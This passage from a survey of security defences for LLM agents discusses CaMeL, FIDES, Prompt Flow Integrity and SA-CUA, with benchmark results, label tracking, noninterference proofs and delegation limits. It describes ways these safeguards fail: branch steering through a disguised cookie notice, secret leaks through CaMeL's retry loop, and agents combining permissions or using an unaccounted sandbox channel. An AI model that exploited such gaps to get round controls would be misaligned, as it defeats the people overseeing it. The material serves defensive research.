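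CaMeL's planning model writes a complete program before the agent reads any data, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) splits the agent in two. A trusted part can use sensitive tools but sees only reference numbers in place of untrusted data, and an untrusted part reads the data with few privileges. The system also checks whether outside data would influence a sensitive action, such as installing software by following a guide found on the web. The guide can influence the agent without containing a hidden command, because the user asked the agent to follow it.

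### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in travel, where the checks rarely interfered and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. No attack succeeded with the checks on, after the researchers excluded three that the benchmark had scored wrongly. However, they had labelled a piece of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it would have to label its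 data by judgement and would probably label more of it as untrusted.

Kim and colleagues report a single score that combines completed tasks with resistance to attack. Prompt Flow Integrity raised this score from 27.84% to 55.67% on AgentDojo, and no attack succeeded. The score doesn't show how much ordinary work the agent could no longer do with the defence in place, because successful attacks already lower the undefended agent's score.

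Results for CaMeL vary widely. In *SecureClaw*, it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks and let through 0.4% of attacks, while Progent completed 82.1% and let through 5.4%. CaMeL's developers reported higher completion rates, which *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in each of the four areas.

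The choice of model explains some of this range, and the settings probably explain more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's data rules halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Without those rules, the fixed program still prevents an attacker from adding steps, but private data can go to the wrong person. CaMeL also needs the format of each tool's answer in advance, because it writes its program before it receives any answers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to groups of agents, had to add that information to every tool description in its two benchmarks.

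Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to agents that use labels. An undefended agent's high score assumes that nobody has to approve its actions, whereas many real products ask the user before each important one. They propose counting the tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals. Their own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model what the labels and rules are, so that it can take them into account when planning. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

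Some of the saving comes from asking one question in place of several. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the email instead of approving each job. This suits a careful user, but one who approves a malicious email without reading it would authorise all ten of the attacker's actions at once.

To make the labels less sweeping, *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. In its AgentDojo tests, it removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods it was compared with, and no attack got past the rule about untrusted data. But the guarantee then depends on the estimate, and a determined attacker would look for inputs that make it wrong. *APPA* (2026) instead keeps the cautious labels and, when they block a call, searches for another permitted way to continue.

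Label tracking can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that a program in CaMeL can reveal a secret by skipping a step. For example, if a program changes a value only when an account balance is low, anyone who sees the unchanged value learns that the balance is not low. But CaMeL marks the value as secret only if the program changes it. CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the tracked code, could also leak a secret one bit at a time.

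Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language for agents and proved, with computer-checked proofs in Lean, that its labels have no such gaps. The property is called noninterference. For any two secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$, and every possible public output $o$,

$$\Pr[o \mid s_1] = \Pr[o \mid s_2]$$

so an observer of the public output learns nothing about which secret the program used. The exact theorem makes an exception for whether the program finishes at all. The proof covers every program in the language, including those that a model writes while running, so it too needs no prediction of the agent's behaviour. An agent built this way completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its data rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

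### Agents that hand out access

So far we have assumed that the policy stays fixed while the agent works. Some agents can change it by starting other agents, creating accounts or granting permissions. Analysing the policy then means working out what anyone might eventually be able to do.

In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman described permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. One might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, and others might add rows and columns. The safety question is whether any series of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacks it.

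"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands, whether those commands could ever add a particular right to a table of access rights. The table can act as a general computer, with rights standing for the symbols in its memory and commands for its steps. If one right appears only when the computer finishes, predicting whether that right will ever appear means predicting whether an arbitrary calculation finishes.

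That rules out a single method that works for every system, but the question can still be answered for many particular systems. If no command can create new users or objects, the table has only finitely many possible states, and a program can in principle search them all. An algorithm can also answer the question if each command makes only a single change.

Analysts of cloud accounts often treat the problem as a search through a graph. Each role, function or resource is a point, and an arrow shows that one can take on, start or access another. GRASP, a research tool from 2024, builds such graphs for serverless applications on AWS. In the ALPS demonstration by Shin and colleagues, function A had no permission to write to a second database but could start function B, which had that permission. A search would find the route from A through B to the database, which neither function's policy shows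 on its own.

The graph stays the same only while nobody edits the policies. If a role can edit them, an analyst can treat the role as already having every permission it could grant to itself or to an account it controls. This gives an upper limit on the role's access without checking every possible edit. It would have shown that Zhang, whose boundary includes no storage actions, can reach storage through the users he creates.

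A similar limit works for agents that start other agents. Suppose the software allows a new agent only if its policy permits nothing that its creator's policy forbids. Then, through any number of generations,

$$A(P_n) \subseteq \dots \subseteq A(P_1) \subseteq A(P_0)$$

A solver can compare each new agent's policy with its creator's, so nobody has to predict how many agents there will be. *Bounded Agents*, which deals with delegation between agents, tests the limits it sets by inserting the harmful call directly. This suits a claim about policy, because a model's ability to spot attacks can't make the limits look more effective than they are. Only 609 of AgentDojo's 949 combinations of task and attack provided a harmful call to insert.

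This inclusion applies only to single calls, so the earlier problems return on a larger scale when there are several agents. An agent with a refund cap of $400 could start ten agents with the same cap, and together they could pay out $4,000 unless they all share one counter. Similarly, one agent may be allowed to read salaries but not send email, and another the reverse. Each obeys its policy, but if they can exchange messages, the salaries can leave the company. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the multi-agent version of CaMeL addresses this kind of problem by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The agents in OpenAI's sandboxes, however, had a channel that nobody had accounted for.

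### What an email means

A rule can control who receives an email, how long it is and whether it has an attachment, but it cannot distinguish a fair summary of a meeting from a damaging lie, because both are strings of characters sent to the same address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that instructions such as "do not share sensitive data" rely on words whose meaning depends on the situation, and that formal policy languages cannot express this dependence.

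Of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to block, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text, usually in a file or message that the agent wrote. One attack goal on AgentDojo was only to make the agent say a certain sentence in its final answer. No gateway would check that answer, because it is not a tool call. This goal accounted for 36% of the successful attacks.

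Sapien can ask a second model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and show it only those two texts. An attacker may fool the second model too. But the gateway allows the email only if both the fixed rule and the model approve it, so a fooled model cannot change the recipient or permit a second message. A solver can still prove what the fixed rule guarantees, regardless of the model's output.

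### Clicks without a structured interface

Agents that operate a computer through its screen raise both the problem of general tools and the problem of meaning, because a rule that allows clicking allows harmful clicks as well as harmless ones. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that designs such as CaMeL and Progent do not suit these agents because they rely on tools with clear meanings. Researchers have offered several replies.

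One approach is to find a better place than the click to check permissions. *ceLLMate* (2025) checks web requests instead, and relies on website developers to list what each request does. *AC4A* (2026) changes what the agent sees. On a game website, it covered the player's history with dark boxes until the agent had read permission, and covered the delete buttons until the agent also had write permission. Both methods need someone to describe each website first. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that desktop programs have no equivalent of web requests.

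They respond by adapting CaMeL to screens. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write a program that can handle whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but they allowed five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, it completed 62 within five attempts and 31 on the first attempt when the defence was in place.

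An attacker cannot add steps to such a program but may influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to the wrong website. They call this branch steering, and it got past both extra checks they tried.

In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) let the planning model see part of the screen. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with everything covered and reveals only the parts that outsiders cannot alter, such as menus and the website operator's own text. It blocks clicks anywhere else. To use a value from a covered area, the agent has to confirm it independently. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends `termcolor`. The planning model predicts the package name before seeing the post's answer, and ordinary software compares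 the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot choose the package.

The table shows results with the model Qwen3.8-27B. The first two rows come from the same set of tasks with hidden attacks, and an attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs:

| Measure | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for screens | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
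| Ordinary desktop tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary website tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

So a structured boundary is possible for screens, contrary to the strongest reading of the original argument, but it prevents the agent from doing almost half of its ordinary work. In a separate test of the covering rules, SA-CUA hid all the free text that outsiders could alter, but also hid more than half of what was safe to show. The best current models may need less protection from these particular attacks. On ten tasks that Seip and colleagues considered hard, Claude Opus 5 with its standard safeguards resisted every attack and completed all ten tasks, while two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Ten tasks cannot establish that a model will resist the next attack, and a structural limit is meant to protect against that attack even if the model does not resist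 it.

SA-CUA protects the agent from outside manipulation but does not prevent it from leaking confidential information, for example by posting it publicly. SA-CUA also cannot safely complete a request such as finding and buying a laptop that meets some condition, if the seller's description is the only evidence of whether the laptop qualifies. A rule could cap the price and fix the delivery address, which would limit the loss if the description were false.
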